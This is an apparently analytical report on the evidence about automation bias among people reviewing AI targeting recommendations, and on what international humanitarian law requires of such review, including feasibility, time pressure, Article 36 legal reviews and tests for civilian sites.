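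Kahn and colleagues also report almost equal rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, and conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The figures don't seem to support this. The cadets' 229 cases of aversion come from 516 rounds, and the advice was right in only about half of those rounds. If all 229 were rejections, cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. More likely, the count includes many cases in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

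The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing than when told it was still in training. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The behavior is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A reviewer who relies on a statement that a system is well tested can be misled if that statement is inaccurate.

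The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They found that willingness to follow an AI adviser, measured by the chance of switching answers, rose from 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. They suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The fall after the peak depends on relatively few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 for AI background on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching is also not the same as automation bias, because it includes changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong.

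The cadets' results suggest that the public can't reliably substitute for military personnel on such a simple task, although Horowitz and Kahn argued that it could.

### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. The study tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 adults online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could reconsider before deciding whether to fire a missile.

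When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time and the online group 67.3 per cent. The students were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds before hearing from the robot, but in only 53.8 per cent after it disagreed. In the online group, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and they had seen pictures of children and of the damage done by drone strikes. Participants were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

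These reversal rates can't be compared directly with the cadets' 8.3 per cent. Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds where the robot disagreed, while Kahn and colleagues counted every round with wrong advice, including those where the person had made the same mistake unaided. The cadets could also check the advice against a picture and a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory. Those who reversed their first answer had rated their confidence in it at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept it. Deferring to a machine that seems competent is not obviously irrational for someone that unsure, and nobody had told the participants that its answers were random.

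The experiment therefore shows how people behave when they are uncertain and can't check, which may well describe a hurried reviewer with little information. It doesn't show how often trained analysts accept bad targets. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

### Serving personnel and other professionals

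The largest study of military personnel, by contrast, found no automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They used a replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

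The result seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But it compares two approval rates, and neither shows how many unjustified strikes the reviewers approved. Suppose only 30 per cent of the proposed strikes are justified, and reviewers approve 60 per cent when a human officer proposes them and 50 per cent when software does. These reviewers trust the software less than the officer but still approve far too many of its targets.

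Analysts may also behave differently in an experiment than in a war. If commanders demand many targets and leave little time to check them, analysts may approve targets quickly because of their orders more than because of any bias. The 20-second checks reported for Lavender may be an example. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants.

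Other studies also suggest that people do not always defer to AI. After a simulation of lethal-force decisions, published by the Australian Army Research Centre, the researchers concluded that participants may not take an AI tool's data into account at all. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer-science students tended to disagree with security recommendations from AI. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets were asked to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. About half moved towards their adviser's view, whether the adviser was a robot or a person.

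Yet experts can still accept a machine's wrong suggestions when they have the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, summarises a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The initial run of correct suggestions may have contributed, since earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

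None of these experiments tests whether a reviewer can find unreported harm near a target. The Israeli study comes closest because its scenarios varied the expected collateral damage, but according to Schneier and Shereshevsky, it tested how participants responded to that damage, not whether they could find more. A direct test would remove a known school from a target's records and give each reviewer one of three files. The first would include a satellite image that shows the school's playground. With the second, reviewers could learn of the school only by requesting a newer image. With the third, no source available to reviewers would reveal the school. Comparing the results would distinguish misses caused by inattention from those caused by a failure to request information or by a lack of data.

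### Why omissions are harder to catch than errors on the screen

If software labels a school as a warehouse, the reviewer can check that label against the playground in the image, but if the school is missing, she has no label to check. A blank area on the map looks the same whether someone searched it last week and found nothing or nobody has ever searched it.

Suppose one target in ten has a school nearby. If the database lists 90 per cent of schools and the screen shows none, the chance that one is there anyway is about 1 in 90. If the database lists only half, the chance is 1 in 19. The screen would look the same in both cases, so the reviewer can't judge the risk without knowing how complete the database is.

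People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for tools in simulated luggage scans. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the scans contained one, but 30 per cent when only one scan in a hundred did. A reviewer who has checked 200 maps without finding a school left off may likewise stop expecting to find one, even though the next map is just as likely to omit one.

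The standard experiments can't measure this kind of failure. Kahn and colleagues note that theirs covered only errors of commission, because participants could correct an answer only after an adviser had given advice. They also excluded the harder rounds from their analysis of automation bias, because one identifying feature was completely hidden and nobody could have checked the advice by eye. That was reasonable for a study of judgement, but it removed the cases most like a target file that omits a school.

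### Errors in a source that reviewers share

A second reviewer catches fewer errors when both reviewers rely on the same flawed database. Suppose a system makes 100 wrong recommendations and each reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors she examines. The first reviewer leaves 20 errors and the second leaves 4. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 errors come from a database both reviewers rely on, and neither can detect them. The reviewers reduce the other 50 errors to 10 and then to 2, but all 50 database errors remain, for a total of 52.

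| Number of reviewers | Errors left if all are visible | Errors left if 50 are in the shared database |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 4 | 52 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 50.4 |

No matter how many reviewers the unit adds, at least 50 errors will remain if they all rely on the database. A third reviewer who used recent images instead of the database would help much more, even if she were less skilled. If she caught only half of the database errors, at most 27 errors would remain.

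Comparing the two reviewers' findings would not reveal the errors that neither can see. If they work separately, each finds 40 of the 50 visible errors, and 32 appear on both lists. Because each has found 80 per cent of what the other found, a statistician might estimate that there were 50 errors in total. The reviewers have found 48 between them, so 2 would seem to remain. In fact 52 remain, including 50 that neither reviewer could see, but the close agreement between the reviewers makes the wrong estimate look reliable.

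Reviewers can also miss the same errors even when they use different databases. If 80 of the 100 errors are obvious and 20 are subtle, two people with the same training may both catch the 80 and miss the 20. The second reviewer then catches nothing the first missed, and 20 errors remain. Only 4 would remain if their mistakes were independent, which a unit would need to test.

### Testing the proposed remedies

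A common proposal is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the machine's answer. Holbrook's participants did this, and most still reversed their answers when the robot disagreed. The cadets also answered first, but they seldom followed wrong advice. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so neither can show how much the order helped. Holbrook and colleagues cite a meal-planning study in which measures that forced people to think for themselves reduced overtrust. Recording first answers also lets the unit send someone else any case where the reviewer changed her mind. In the laboratory experiment, the students would have been right more often if they had kept their first answers.

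Whether a reviewer notices an object that the software left out depends as much on what she is asked to judge as on when she is asked. If she first decides only whether the target is a military objective, she may never look at the buildings around it. If she has to list every large building in a recent image and say what each one is for, she may find a school that the software missed. She can't recognize a school that looks like an office block, so this remedy depends on the image showing what a building is for.

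Showing a reviewer the source and date of each piece of data gives her something specific to question, such as a ten-year-old label. More explanation does not necessarily do this. In the Israeli study, extra detail made participants as willing to act on the software's information as on a human officer's, which helps only if the information is correct. *From Text to Trust* found in experiments that analysis written by a large language model made no significant difference to overreliance or underreliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending. A fluent paragraph about an old database entry could make the entry seem better supported than it is.

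A school missing from the data has no entry and therefore no date. To help reviewers catch such omissions, the screen would have to show when someone last searched each part of the area for civilian objects, and which images they used. "No school found, searched on 3 February" and "no search recorded" should look different on the map. No experiment described here tests such a display, but it would at least show the reviewer whether a search was recorded where no school is marked.

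Evidence on warning people about AI errors is mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants sorted images by their mix of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one particular mix. People working without the AI misclassified 4 per cent of those images. With the AI, unwarned participants misclassified 35 per cent and warned participants 32 per cent. After the researchers took the AI away, the rates fell to 24 and 15 per cent. The warning seems to have reduced the bias that remained afterwards more than the mistakes people made while the AI was advising them.

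A confidence score for each recommendation should be more useful than a general warning, provided someone has checked the scores against real outcomes. A unit could test whether its reviewers give such scores too much weight by adapting the experiment in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, in which mock examiners compared a suspect's face with three possible matches that researchers had randomly assigned high, medium or low confidence scores. If reviewers find the highest-scoring match most convincing even when the scores are meaningless, they are relying more on the score than on the image. Even an accurate score, such as "95 per cent likely to be a warehouse", gives no information about buildings that the software never assessed.

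A unit could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known ones. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into luggage scans. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, since Wolfe's results suggest that people search better when there is more to find, and it would interrupt the long runs of correct answers that seem to encourage automation bias. The planted cases must never reach anyone who could order a strike.

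The unit has to plant some errors that reviewers are likely to miss for the same reason. If it only mislabels buildings that are plain in the image, it may measure a catch rate of 80 per cent and conclude that two reviewers are enough. If it also deletes known schools from a test copy of the database, reviewers who rely on the database will miss them, and the unit will discover a shared weakness that comparing the reviewers' lists could not reveal. It also has to plant enough errors to estimate the catch rate reliably. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 80 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent.

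Rotating reviewers should help most with fatigue. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Their detection rate with automatic cues did not fall, so a supervisor checking only that rate would have missed the change. Alert participants did no better with the cues than without them.

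Rotating reviewers does less to remove habits learned from the software. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors without it, and showed no sign of recovering as the trials went on. A new reviewer who has used the same tool for months may therefore repeat the old reviewer's mistakes. She may also lack local knowledge. An analyst who has watched one town for two years might remember a school that appears in no database, but her replacement would not.

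## How much review the law requires when time is short

Most ways of catching more errors take time, whether a reviewer orders a newer image, asks a colleague or searches the area around a target again. Additional Protocol I requires only feasible checks and precautions, so how long a review must last depends on what "feasible" means and on whether an attacker can justify a shorter review by a shortage of time that she created.

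### What counts as feasible

The treaty doesn't define "feasible". The usual definition, practicable or practically possible in light of humanitarian and military considerations, came out of a disagreement. When the United Kingdom signed the treaty in 1977, it said that attackers could weigh all the circumstances at the time in deciding what was feasible, including those that affected the success of the operation. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, recounts the objection that this seemed to let armies put their own interests ahead of civilians. On ratifying the treaty, the United Kingdom added humanitarian considerations to its statement. Belgium, Spain and Italy adopted the same definition, and in 1996 states wrote it into a treaty on mines and booby traps, which the United States has joined.

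An attacker's obligations depend on the means available to her. Quéguiner reads the law as requiring every army to systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it, though not to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment. If doubt remains, the army must get more information before attacking. It also needs information about the target's surroundings, and if time has passed since planners approved the target, someone must confirm that nothing has changed.

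The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY prosecutor called the duty to verify "high but not absolute". It thought commanders and aircrews must have some discretion over which available resources to use. Its report only advised the prosecutor on whether to investigate, so it carries less weight than a judgment.

The committee also warned against judging precautions by one incident, writing that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. Quéguiner answers that a good overall record doesn't rule out a violation in a particular case. At the same success rate, a larger campaign also produces more failures. If 99 per cent of strikes hit lawful targets, one strike in 100 hits an unlawful target, which amounts to 130 in a campaign of 13,000 strikes, the Pentagon's total for 38 days in Iran.

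### Weighing lives against military cost

Wolf turns the definition into a comparison: a check is feasible if the civilian lives it would save outweigh its military disadvantages, such as delay, staff time, danger to the attacker's own troops, or real targets that escape. He contrasts this with the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects, which applies however much it disadvantages the attacker.

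Wolf's test explains why an army can't refuse a check merely because it slows things down. But the test is more lenient in one respect than a plain reading of "practically possible". Suppose a commander could easily look at a recent image of a target but thinks an error very unlikely. The plain reading requires her to look because she can, whereas under Wolf's test she could argue that the check would save too few lives to be worth a reviewer's time.

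That argument depends on how often the records are wrong, which she may not know. The error rate affects how many lives a check would save, so a force that has never measured it can't say that the benefit is small. As with proportionality, there is also no common unit for comparing lives with delay, so two honest officers could reach different answers from the same facts.

### Constant care

Article 57 opens with a broader duty to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects. *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law, lists this duty as customary law.

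Quéguiner argues that constant care has legal force of its own, though some lawyers treat it as a preamble to the detailed precautions because its wording is general. The detailed precautions apply to attacks, whereas constant care applies to all "military operations", including troop movements and manoeuvres before any fighting. The ICRC's commentary extends "military operations" to any activity that armed forces carry out with a view to combat.

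If that is right, the duty of constant care covers decisions that are not themselves attacks, such as how many analysts a wartime command assigns to review and whether it updates its old records. A command could then breach the duty by letting its target files go out of date, even before it picks a target from them. But these rules apply only in an armed conflict, so the duty doesn't directly govern how an army keeps its files in peacetime. An officer who uses a peacetime file to plan an attack must still verify it.

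### The argument from speed

A commander can defend a very short review by arguing that the duty to verify extends only to what is feasible, which depends on the time available. On this argument, a brief review can be lawful in a fast operation because there is little time to verify.

The statement about feasibility comes directly from the treaty, and the statement about time follows from the definition, since the time available is one of the circumstances of an attack. The conclusion is also true, but only about how much checking an attacker must do. A lack of time does not lower how sure she must be before attacking. Quéguiner writes that a commander may attack only once she is convinced, on all the information she has, that the target is military, and that bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction. If four minutes of checking leave a real doubt about whether a building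 is a school, she must not attack, even if nobody could have done more in that time.

The claim that fast operations leave little time for review is weak because it leaves out the army's own role in making them fast. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva, argues that feasibility is "not infinitely elastic", and that an army that adopts an AI-enabled method that shortens the time for checking can't then use the shortage as an excuse. The briefing mentions Project ASGARD, a prototype that British forces tried out in Estonia in 2025 and presented as able to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. On this view, an officer who used such a system couldn't excuse inadequate review by saying she had only minutes, because her own army chose to work that fast.

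No treaty article says that an attacker can't justify less review by citing time pressure it created. The best argument for such a rule is that an army could otherwise reduce its duty to almost nothing by ordering everyone to hurry. But the standard definition of feasible precautions refers to all the circumstances at the time, with no exception for those the attacker created. Taken literally, the rule would also cover too much, since attackers usually choose when to attack and have always tried to move faster than their enemies.

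Defenders of speed reply that attacking quickly is a military advantage in itself. Hitting 100 air-defence sites in one night, before their crews can move or hide, achieves more than hitting five a night for 20 nights, and it puts fewer aircrew at risk. The law gives this some weight. Wolf counts delay as a military disadvantage, and the ICTY committee accepted that a commander choosing between weapons may consider the timeliness of the attack and the risk to her own forces. The committee's remark was about weapons, in a passage on environmental damage, so it only indirectly supports a shorter check of what the target is.

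A fast campaign might also save civilians by shortening the war, but an officer approving one target can hardly know that saving 20 minutes will end the war sooner. Suppose that skipping a two-day review of 1,000 targets leaves ten civilian buildings on the list, and the strikes on them kill 150 people. Even if skipping the review ended the war two days earlier, it would save lives overall only if those two days of war would have killed more than 150 civilians. Starting the campaign two days later also would not necessarily make it longer.

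Stewart and Hinds (2023), two ICRC advisers, argue in *Algorithms of war* that a higher tempo often increases the danger to civilians, which is why armies sometimes practise "tactical patience", or deliberate waiting. Extra time lets people observe and understand more, and work out alternatives, including a warning or no strike at all. They are also sceptical of the case for using software to speed up the early steps and leave more time for the final decision. Officers come to understand a situation by planning for it, so an officer who receives a finished plan may not know enough to judge it. This objection is persuasive for software that drafts plans, but seems less so for clerical work such as fetching old records.

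### A launcher and a building

Suppose a mobile launcher has left its shelter and will fire at a city in 12 minutes, a deadline the enemy has set. If analysts need eight minutes to find the launcher and plot its position, the reviewer has four, whereas software that does this in one minute leaves her 11. In this case a faster system allows a longer review, provided the commander doesn't use the time saved to attack sooner.

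Quéguiner accepts that targets that appear suddenly call for a quicker analysis using criteria set in advance, as long as the analysis still allows real precautions. The reviewer might confirm from live video that the vehicle is a launcher, look for people nearby, and check a map that colleagues prepared the week before, showing schools along the road. Human Rights Watch's objection is weak here, unless the commander knew that launchers would appear and assigned nobody to review them.

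Urgency can also rest on a mistake. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide attack at Kabul's airport, a US drone strike in the city killed ten civilians. The Americans believed that a car was carrying a bomb. The head of US Central Command later said they "did not have the luxury of time" to study the pattern of life (who comes and goes around a place, and when). Stewart and Hinds point out that no tool can speed up this kind of observation, because people's routines unfold in real time. Older video would have been a poor substitute because the Taliban had just captured the city. An attacker may have to act quickly against a bomb, but only if there is good evidence of one.

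Now suppose the target is a naval building that has been in a database for ten years, and the planners want to hit it on the first night to surprise the enemy. Surprise limits when they can strike, but reviewers could have started checking satellite images months earlier without the enemy noticing. At Minab, for example, the wall and the separate entrance were about nine years old when the missiles hit.

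If political leaders give the command only two days' notice, it can strike the buildings its staff have confirmed on the first night and leave the others for the second. The enemy could move whatever is inside the remaining buildings in the meantime. That risk would justify haste if the commander had evidence of it for a particular building, but a general preference for striking many targets on the first night would not. A fixed building can also contain a fleeting target, such as a visiting general. His visit may justify a quick check that he has arrived, but it doesn't justify an earlier failure to find out what the building was for.

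The need for speed therefore justifies less review for the launcher, but mostly not for the building. In each case, the answer depends on what the attacker would lose by delaying that particular strike for that particular check, rather than on whether she benefits from speed in general.

### Whether better tools raise the standard

The feasibility requirement can also increase what attackers have to do as their tools improve. A check that once took an analyst all day may have been impracticable for 1,000 targets, but an army can't call it impracticable once software does it in seconds. Under the ICTY committee's standard, forces must use available technical means to identify targets, so an army with a tool that reliably compares old records with new images would find it hard to justify not using it.

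An army would be obliged to use the tool but not to accept its answers. Rich armies would also have to do more than poor ones, since Quéguiner's reading doesn't oblige anyone to buy advanced equipment. An army could in theory limit its duties by never buying such a tool, but it would then waste missiles on empty buildings.

A harder case is an army that buys software to find targets but none to check them. The duty to verify probably doesn't require it to buy checking software. But Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in the choice of methods. Together with the duty of constant care, this supports an argument that an army should not adopt a method that produces targets faster than it can check them. The army could comply by slowing down the target-finding software.

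Stewart and Hinds see some promise in tools that protect civilians, such as software that alerts forces to the presence of civilians or recognises the emblems that mark hospitals. They also cite the ICRC's advice that forces fighting in cities consult open sources, including the internet, for information about civilians. Software could search far more of these sources than an analyst. Stewart and Hinds add that someone should check the output against other sources, because it may be biased or wrong.

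An army isn't obliged to use a tool merely because it is available. Human Rights Watch argues that armies are fielding AI systems faster than anyone can test them properly, and that data from one war may be a poor test of how a system will perform in another. If a tool misses half of the buildings that have changed use, a message of "no change found" could make reviewers less careful than they would be without it. If it flags nearly every building, checking the flags takes up the time the tool was meant to save. The strength of the argument from better tools therefore depends on the evidence that the tool works where the army means to use it.

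### How far 240 reviewer-hours go

Suppose a command wants to strike 1,000 targets in a day and thinks each needs 30 minutes of review. That takes 500 reviewer-hours. Twenty reviewers working 12-hour shifts provide 240 hours, or about 14 minutes per target if nobody takes a break. If two people have to review each target separately, each reviewer has about seven minutes per target. Any one of three changes would let the command give each target 30 minutes.

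| Change | What it requires |
|---|---|
| More reviewers | 42 instead of 20 |
| More time | Just over two days instead of one |
| Fewer targets | 480 on the first day instead of 1,000 |

None of these looks impossible, so the 14 minutes are at least partly the command's own choice. Wolf's test offers a way to judge that choice. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 buildings have become civilian, and reviewers find 60 per cent of these in 14 minutes and 80 per cent in 30. The longer review leaves four civilian buildings on the list instead of eight. If each strike on such a building would kill 15 people, the extra 260 hours of work would save about 60 lives. The commander must weigh this against borrowing 22 analysts for a day or leaving about half the list until later. Unless many important targets would escape in the meantime, the longer review seems feasible. But the gain depends on giving reviewers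 newer information, because the old record will not show that a building has since become a school, however long they study it.

Reviewers need not spend the same time on every target. Suppose a tool flags 100 of the 1,000 buildings as possibly changed, including 18 of the 20 that have changed. If reviewers spend an hour on each flagged building, they use 100 hours and have 140 left for the other 900, or about nine minutes each. Most of the dangerous cases get much more attention, but the two the tool missed get less than before, from reviewers who have some reason to think those buildings are safe.

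The length of each review cannot be worked out from the number of strikes alone, because reviewers may have started before the day of the attack. If the 20 reviewers did all their work that day, 1,000 strikes would mean 14 minutes each. If they had started 30 days earlier, they would have had 7,200 hours, or more than seven hours a target. The strike count may also treat several weapons aimed at one target as several strikes, or one compound as a single target although each of its buildings needs a separate check.

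A low daily count of approved targets doesn't show that each was reviewed carefully, since an officer can approve the day's only target in 20 seconds. The officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine said how long the check took, so their account, if accurate, is better evidence than any daily total. Human Rights Watch cites Pentagon figures that show a surge in the use of Maven during the Iran campaign, but staff might have used the system more because they were approving more targets or because they were examining each one more closely.

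### Whether the law requires a human reviewer

No IHL treaty requires a person to examine every target that software proposes. Article 57 places the duty to verify on the people who plan or decide upon an attack, but it does not specify how they must do so. On the most natural reading, an attacker must have a well-founded belief that the target is military and must use human review wherever it is a feasible way to reduce the risk of error. Given the error rates reported for current systems, human review is nearly always a feasible way to reduce that risk.

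Some existing weapons support this reading. Warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot, and states haven't treated these guns as unlawful in themselves. A person decides to switch the gun on in a place where almost anything flying at the ship as fast as a missile is a weapon. Nobody can be nearly as sure in advance about the buildings in a town.

Other writers want a stricter rule. Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, argues that effective human judgment must be "a hard requirement" before and throughout any military operation. Human Rights Watch argues that existing law already presupposes a person with the training, information and time to exercise judgment, because deciding whether harm is excessive requires it. Stewart and Hinds similarly conclude that software should inform human judgment but "cannot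 displace" it in decisions that put people's lives at risk. Wolf focuses mainly on precautions outside the reviewer's control but still considers human oversight essential.

States' public statements mostly concern responsibility. The US Law of War Manual, as quoted by Stewart and Hinds, places the duty to comply with the law on persons, not weapons, and China's ethical norms for AI make humans the "ultimately responsible entities". An army could accept both statements and still let one officer approve a list of 1,000 targets without opening any of their files. The Pentagon's policy that humans must select every target goes further, but a government can change its policy without breaking IHL.

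States have also made joint commitments, including a 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI and a 2025 Paris declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons. Human Rights Watch considers such commitments too abstract. At the UN talks in June 2026, it called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards. The ICRC has urged states since 2021 to adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons, but that proposal doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. As of late 2026, these efforts do not appear to have produced a binding rule requiring a person to review each recommendation.

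The disagreement would matter most if the software became very good. Suppose a well-tested tool removes 95 of every 100 wrong targets, and a human reviewer finds two of the remaining five. If human review is only a means of reducing error, the law requires it as long as finding those two is worth the time it takes. If human judgment is a requirement in itself, she must review the targets even if she finds no errors. A reviewer who has time only to click "approve" would not meet the requirement under either view, because she catches no errors and exercises no judgment.

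## Designing the review process

A review process has to begin before the software goes into use and continue after the strike, because some errors are easiest to catch before a recommendation reaches the reviewer and others come to light only after the strike. The table lists the steps in order. Steps marked "legally required" follow from rules that bind every state, to the extent that the steps are feasible. Those marked "arguably required" follow from a reasonable reading of the law that some states or lawyers would dispute. IHL does not require the steps marked "good practice".

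| Stage | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Legal review of the software | Arguably required |
| Before use | Tests on protected emblems and civilian sites | Arguably required |
| Before use | Links between databases | Good practice in peacetime; arguably required in war |
| For each target | Dated evidence that the target is military | Evidence legally required; showing its date is good practice |
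| For each target | Independent search for civilian use | Arguably required |
| For each target | Map of what is nearby | Knowledge of the surroundings legally required; the map is good practice |
| For each target | Check for indirect effects | Legally required for immediate harm; arguably for slower harm |
| For each target | Written reason for approval | Good practice |
| For each target | Right of any reviewer to stop the strike | Good practice |
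| Before launch | Fresh check of the target | Arguably required |
| Before launch | Cancelling or suspending an attack that proves unlawful | Legally required |
| Afterwards | Assessment of damage and civilian harm | Arguably required |
| Afterwards | Investigation of possible war crimes | Legally required |
| Afterwards | Correction of the data | Arguably required |

### Legal review of the software

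Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Unlike most of IHL, this duty applies in peacetime, so reviewers could find a flaw in a targeting system years before a war. But the treaty doesn't define "means or method of warfare", and lawyers disagree about whether the phrase covers software that only makes recommendations.

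On a narrow reading, the legal review requirement covers weapons and the equipment that directs them. It would not cover decision-support software, which supplies information much as a map does, and few people would expect a legal review of a map. If the requirement covered everything that informs an attack, lawyers would also have to review ordinary spreadsheets.

A blog post published by the ICRC (2022) argues for reviewing all "technologies of warfare", because unarmed technology can affect an army's capabilities as much as its weapons can. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that AI for automatic target recognition is a means of warfare whether it runs in a missile or a data centre. That seems right for software that guides a missile, but less obvious for software that gives an analyst a list. There is a better argument for reviewing the list software as part of a "method" of warfare. A force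 that scores every resident of a city and attacks people above a threshold has adopted a new way of choosing whom to attack, even if its missiles are old.

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja suggest an approach that doesn't depend on the definition. A state would look at what each function of a system does and, if international law regulates that activity, check that its forces can use the function lawfully. Lawyers would then review the parts of Maven that propose targets or outline nearby buildings, but could probably skip a tool that schedules truck repairs.

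According to Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the treaty, but fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The United States conducts them as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law. Israel calls them the best instrument for ensuring that it uses only lawful means, but doesn't say that customary law requires them. Buchan finds a narrower duty in the Geneva Conventions, which oblige every state to "ensure respect" for IHL. In his view, a state must therefore check a new weapon, means or method before fielding it. This argument depends less on whether software meets the disputed definition, because software that puts schools on target lists threatens respect for IHL either way.

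Few targeting systems would be unlawful in every use, so the most useful result of a review is a set of conditions on how the system may be used. Lawyers might approve a system for finding vehicles in open desert but not for classifying buildings in towns. They need test results to set such limits, but Goussac and Liivoja note that the developer often holds these results and that contracts can prevent it from sharing them, so a government should secure access before it buys. Buchan adds that commanders in the field may lack the technical knowledge to review complex AI, even with a legal adviser.

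Developers also update AI systems far more often than manufacturers redesign missiles. Maven's language models changed during 2026, so a review from January might be largely out of date by September. Repeating the whole review for every update would be impractical, but a state could decide in advance which changes reopen it, such as a new model, data source, type of target or region.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the department buys or modifies an autonomous weapon. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the department's AI policy to software that influences target development or the choice of weapons.

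### Testing on emblems and civilian sites

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical and relief staff, buildings and vehicles that IHL protects. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* states that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers. It proposes a pass/fail test that a system would fail if it recommended a strike where a protected emblem was present. Before deployment, regional commanders would also have to certify that the system had passed tests reflecting local aid groups and civilian conditions.

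Passing a small test is weak evidence that a system is reliable. If a system makes no mistakes in 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The test images also need to resemble what the sensors will capture in use. After Israeli drones hit a World Central Kitchen aid convoy in April 2024, the Israeli military said that the operators could not see the logos on the vehicles at night. A test using only clear daytime images would not reveal that problem.

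Emblem recognition would not have saved the school in Minab, because schools don't carry a red cross. Hospitals are protected even without an emblem, so software must not treat a missing emblem as evidence that a building is military. The tests should therefore include unmarked schools, markets, and clinics in ordinary houses.

Testers should also check what the whole system does when its sources conflict. They could give it a record that lists a building as a naval facility and an image of the same building with a football pitch and painted walls. An image model might recognise the pitch, but the system could still recommend a strike if no component compares the image with the record.

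The argument that such tests are legally required is based on the duty to take feasible precautions in choosing methods of attack. This argument is fairly strong because the tests cost little compared with the system and the developers can run them before a war.

### Linking the databases

Straight Arrow News reports that the outdated records on Iran came from the Modernized Integrated Database and MARS, the newer platform intended to replace it. The note an analyst made about Minab in 2019 was in another tool. A search by location could have connected the note to those records, for example by listing every note in any system within 100 metres of a proposed target.

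Linking the systems is hard. One database may record a whole base as a single point and another may record each building, so the search could miss a relevant note or attach it to the wrong building. Classification rules may also prevent a targeting officer from reading the note, but she could still see that it exists and whom to ask about it. Someone must be responsible for resolving each conflict by a deadline, or the target record will accumulate unread notes.

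### Reviewing one target

Suppose the software recommends a strike on an army vehicle depot, based on a database entry from 2016. The reviewer asks what supports the entry and learns that it rests on a single image from 2015. The image is good evidence that the site was a depot in 2015, so she orders a new one to check whether it still is. The new image shows ten large vehicles in two yards.

A second analyst then looks for civilian use without seeing the recommendation or the database label. She identifies six of the vehicles as buses and notices a canopy with a queue under it. An analyst who expected a depot might have taken all ten vehicles for army lorries. She also searches public sources, which can be quick. Hudson cites a Reuters investigation which found that the Minab school had a public website with photographs of its pupils. It turns out that the south yard has become a bus station,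 but the army still loads ammunition in the north yard.

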